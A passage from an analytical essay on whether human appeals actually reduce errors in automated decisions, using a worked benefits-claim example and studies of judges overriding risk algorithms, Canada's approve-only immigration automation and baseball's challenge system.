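A court that let burglars choose to be sentenced by a program would probably let them appeal to a judge. Most schemes for machine decisions include a similar safeguard. EU law gives people who consent to a solely automated decision a right to human intervention, and Vos has raised the possibility of a final human appeal in every case. Supporters reason that if a person can correct the machine's mistakes, choosing the machine risks little more than a delay. Whether they are right depends on how good the reviewer is and how many appeals deserve to succeed.

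### An appeal that adds mistakes

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims, half of them valid, and a computer program decides them. The program gets 10% of each half wrong, so it refuses 50 valid claims and pays 50 invalid ones, 100 errors in total. All 500 refused claimants appeal to an official, who reverses 80% of the wrong refusals but only 10% of the correct ones.

Only 50 of the 500 refusals were wrong. The official fixes 40 errors by reversing 80% of those, but adds 45 by reversing 10% of the 450 correct refusals. The office ends up with 105 errors, five more than if nobody had appealed, even though the official judged most of the appeals correctly.

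If m is the share of appeals that deserve to succeed, this official reduces the number of errors only when:

0.8 × m > 0.1 × (1 − m)

So m has to be above one in nine, or about 11%, and here it is 10%. If the official stays the same, a more accurate program makes the problem worse, because the official has fewer wrong refusals to correct and more right ones to overturn by mistake.

| Program's error rate | Errors before appeals | Fixed | Added | Errors after appeals |
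|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 4% | 40 | 16 | 48 | 72 |

The totals don't show who bears the errors. With the 10% program, appeals cut the number of valid claimants who go unpaid from 50 to 10 but raise the number of invalid claims paid from 50 to 95. Review makes the machine much safer for people with valid claims, whose chance of losing falls from 10% to 2%, but taxpayers pay for the extra invalid claims. An office that thinks refusing a valid claim is at least 13% worse than paying an invalid one should keep the appeals.

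In the builder's dispute, whichever side lost would ask for a review, so a human would decide every case. If half the claims were valid, an official who recognises 80% of valid claims and wrongly grants 10% of invalid ones would make 150 errors in 1,000 cases. The parties would get this human error rate even though they had paid for the machine.

Discouraging appeals over invalid claims would help. If each claim is worth £1,000, the office could ask for a £120 deposit and return it to anyone who wins. A person with an invalid claim would expect to gain £100 and lose £108, so they wouldn't appeal, while a person with a valid claim would expect to gain £800 and lose £24. If everyone knew whether their claim was valid, only the 50 wrongly refused claimants would appeal, and errors would fall to 60. But many people don't know, and someone whose benefits have just stopped may not have £120. The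 office could instead ask appellants to identify a specific mistake or supply a new document, which costs them no money but favours people who are good with forms.

### How well people correct machines

The official's success rates are invented, and the evidence on real people is mostly discouraging. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, most of them students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had done in a maths test. Participants chose to get recommendations from either an algorithm or another person, knowing that both missed by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit each recommendation unchanged, and the other could change it.

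People who couldn't change the algorithm's predictions chose it 66% of the time. Letting people make changes raised that by 7 percentage points, but it also made the predictions slightly worse, increasing the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. People adjusted 60% of the worst quarter of recommendations, compared with 64% of the better ones, and when they did change one of the worst, they changed it by less.

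A likely reason is that participants saw the same nine facts about each pupil as the algorithm did. If a brilliant pupil had an unremarkable profile, the profile would mislead both. The participants were also students working without feedback, and an expert might have done better.

In earlier experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, letting people adjust a model improved results because it led them to use the model instead of their own less accurate guesses. Here the alternative was equally accurate, so no such gain offset the bad corrections.

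Judges have more expertise and information than students. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who could override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. It compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency would not be mistaken for poor judgment. Overrides raised missed court dates and rearrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by overriding at random.

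The remaining tenth of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Their politics and experience were similar to their colleagues', but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They differed from the weaker judges in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing about a different defendant's arrest for a serious violent offence.

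According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the sample had only 62 judges, so the best tenth is about six people. Someone with a right to human review usually can't ask for one of them.

Overrides can also serve aims the machine wasn't designed for. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examined a score that Virginia introduced to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. Fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative got one, and reoffending did not clearly fall, partly because judges were lenient with young offenders despite their high scores. If judges had always followed the score, young defendants' chance of imprisonment would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. The actual rise was 4 points.

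Those judges were making mistakes by the score's standard, but the mistakes helped young defendants, and many people think youth should count in an offender's favour. With the same discretion, however, judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac estimated that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

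In the first randomised trial in real courtrooms, judges who saw a risk score followed it 70% of the time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. These judges' error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see the score.

None of these studies tested an appeal. The judges and students had the machine's advice when they first decided, whereas an appellant can tell a reviewer what is missing from the file. Catherine Taylor, whose background check confused her with somebody else, needed to be able to do that. The results for the best bail judges suggest that review works when it adds relevant new facts, and the Zurich results suggest that it does little when the reviewer only rereads the old ones.

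### A reviewer with little room to disagree

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argued that such rules create a false sense of security, because an agency can adopt a faulty system and point to the human who supervises it. When something goes wrong, that frontline employee gets the blame instead of the agency or the company that sold the system. Some policies also leave it to the affected person to request the review. Green does mention a success in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff caught errors in their screening tool.

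A reviewer may also have trouble forming an independent view. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system, and incorrect support affected their judgments. An appeals office could reduce this risk by having reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's. That takes longer than checking a draft, which is what the human behind the AI Arbitrator does, so it gives up some of the saving.

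Reviewers also consider how a decision could affect them. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, presumably because a judge who releases someone on advice is easier to defend if that person reoffends. An official who upholds a program's refusal has the same protection, while one who reverses it has to justify the decision alone. The official in the example might then reverse 40% of wrong refusals instead of 80%, leaving 30 valid claimants unpaid instead of 10.

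### What review does besides correcting errors

Defenders of review can accept all this and still want to keep it, because an appeal gives people a hearing as well as a chance to change the result. Wang and colleagues cite research in which having a say made people feel more fairly treated even when it came too late to affect the decision. The job seekers in their own study valued an appeal without being told how well it worked. Feeling heard is a real benefit, but it makes a bad appeal system hard to detect, since people may like it about as much as a good one. A person deciding whether to choose the machine also needs to know whether an appeal is likely to correct a mistake or will only give them a hearing.

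Appeals can also reveal faults in the program. If 30 of the 40 wrong refusals that the official fixed came from one cause, such as misread handwriting on a medical form, the office could repair it, and the program would make 70 errors instead of 100 in the next 1,000 claims, before any appeals. That lasting gain outweighs the five extra errors. But 45 of the official's 85 reversals were wrong, so retraining the program on all 85 would teach it the official's mistakes. Nobody will appeal against receiving money they weren't owed, so to find those errors the office has to check a random sample of all its decisions, including the approvals.

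The third reply is that review leaves someone answerable. This is the weakest of the three if the reviewer has four minutes and no power over the program, because the public can then blame someone but gets no improvement. Green proposes putting the duty on the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. The benefits office could meet the evidence requirement by testing its officials on a few hundred old claims whose correct outcome it knows. This test would have revealed the 10% of wrong reversals before the office offered anyone an appeal.

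### Machines that can only approve

Another design lets the machine approve applications but never refuse them. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses models to approve straightforward applications and "never to automatically refuse applicants", according to its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*. Often the program approves only part of a case. It may find a visitor eligible, but an officer can overturn that finding, checks whether the person may enter the country, and makes the final decision. For some types of application, the department can automate the whole approval, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. With privately sponsored refugees, the program approves routine sponsors and an officer assesses the refugee, according to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*.

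In the benefits example, an approve-only rule gives the same totals as if every refused claimant appealed. The program pays 500 claims, the official decides the other 500, and the office makes 105 errors. The advantage is that claimants don't have to ask for a review. If only half of the 50 wrongly refused claimants appealed, the official would correct 20 of the refusals, but under the approve-only rule the official sees all 50 claims and corrects 40.

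Officers may still treat the files that a program has passed over as doubtful. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports a study, supported by immigration lawyers' experience, that describes automated sorting as shaping outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal. If suspicion lowered the share of valid claims that officers recognise from 80% to 50%, they would refuse 25 valid claimants out of 50 instead of 10, and the office could still truthfully say that a human had made every refusal. Mixing in some unmarked files that the program would have approved would make it harder for officers to presume that a file is doubtful, and would also show how they treat good claims.

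A rule that lets the machine approve but not refuse suits visas, benefits and insurance claims, where the institution can bear the consequences of a wrong approval. It doesn't suit the dispute over the tiles, because any award to the builder is also a decision against the client.

### A trial run that does not bind

In two-sided disputes, the machine could propose a result that binds only if both sides accept it. Both would file their evidence, whereas the American Arbitration Association's simulator takes evidence from only one side. Each side could then see how the machine handled the actual case before giving up anything.

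The loser could refuse the machine's proposal, but would then have to pay for a human arbitrator. If arbitration would cost each side $2,000 and the machine proposes that the client pay the builder $11,000, the client should accept unless he expects a human to award less than $9,000. The builder should accept unless she expects more than $13,000. If both expect an award between those figures, both do better by agreeing, and neither has to trust the machine in advance.

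The arrangement works less well when arbitration costs less, because there is then a narrower range of figures that both sides would accept. It also favours the side that can better afford to wait. If the case goes to arbitration, the arbitrator shouldn't see the machine's figure of $11,000, because it may become the starting point for a decision that is supposed to be made afresh.

### Appealing from the human to the machine

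In 2026, Major League Baseball reversed the usual order of machine decision and human review. A human umpire calls each pitch a ball or a strike. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call, and a camera system then makes the final decision. Each team can challenge until it has been wrong twice, according to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*.

Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reported that players made 10,557 challenges in the first season, about 4.35 a game, and won 5,686 of them, or 54%. In the benefits example, everyone appealed because it was free, so only 10% of appeals deserved to succeed. But players had to save their challenges for calls they thought were wrong. If 54 of every 100 benefits appeals deserved to succeed, the same fallible official would fix about 43 errors and introduce about five new ones.

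A limited right to challenge rewards people who know when to use it. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. J.T. Realmuto of Philadelphia won 81%, the best rate among catchers who challenged often, while Milwaukee's William Contreras, who challenged most, won 57%. In court, such a right would favour insurers and others who bring many cases.

Baseball also has an advantage over most disputes, because a challenge has a correct answer. The rules define the strike zone as 17 inches wide, with its top at 53.5% of the player's height. A litigant might safely appeal to a machine over whether a judge added up the interest properly or missed a deadline. For a burglar's sentence, the machine could at most report that 36 months is far outside the usual range, and a second judge could then review the sentence.

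Where there is no such measurement, the totals are the same as before if the benefits official decides first instead and all the refused claimants appeal to the program, provided the two make their mistakes independently.

| Who decides | Valid claims refused | Invalid claims paid | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official only | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Program only | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Program, then official on appeal | 10 | 95 | 105 |
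| Official, then program on appeal | 10 | 95 | 105 |

A claimant gets paid if either the official or the machine approves the claim, whichever goes first. Putting the official first costs more, because the official has to decide 1,000 claims instead of 500, but everyone gets a human hearing without asking and nobody faces a machine unless they choose to. An applicant who distrusts a prejudiced official would also be able to turn to the machine, a remedy that a right to human review can't provide.

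### What a fair offer would disclose

The table contains most of what the claimant needs to know. The office could tell people that the program refuses 10 of every 100 valid claims and its officials refuse 20, and that an official reverses 8 of every 10 wrong refusals on appeal. It should always give the program's figure and the officials' figure together. In a dispute with two sides, each side would also need to know how often the other wins when it should lose.

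People need these rates for their own group and after appeals, because a program that treats groups equally can still leave them with unequal results if one group appeals less often. Suppose the program wrongly refuses 100 valid claimants from each of two groups, and 90 people in the first group appeal but only 40 in the second. If the official reverses 80% of the refusals appealed, 28 people in the first group and 68 in the second remain wrongly refused, a difference that a bias audit of the program alone would miss.

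Error rates for small groups are uncertain, and the office should say so when it offers the choice. A 10% error rate based on 50 valid claims could reflect a true rate from about 2% to 18%. With 1,000 claims, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%. An office with few cases from a group may have to admit that it doesn't know the error rate for that group.

The rate at which officials reverse the program's decisions is a poor substitute for error rates, though it is the easiest figure to publish. A high rate could mean that the program is bad or that the officials are too generous, and a low one could mean that the program is good or that nobody reads the appeals. The office should also disclose how long a reviewer spends on a case, whether the reviewer sees new evidence and can change the result, and whether the review starts from the machine's answer. Someone who knows that a reviewer will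 spend only five minutes on the same file can judge how much protection an appeal offers.

Telling people how to request an alternative does little to help them if none is available. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit and to tell candidates how to request an alternative process. But Wang and colleagues point out that the rules don't require the employer to provide one.
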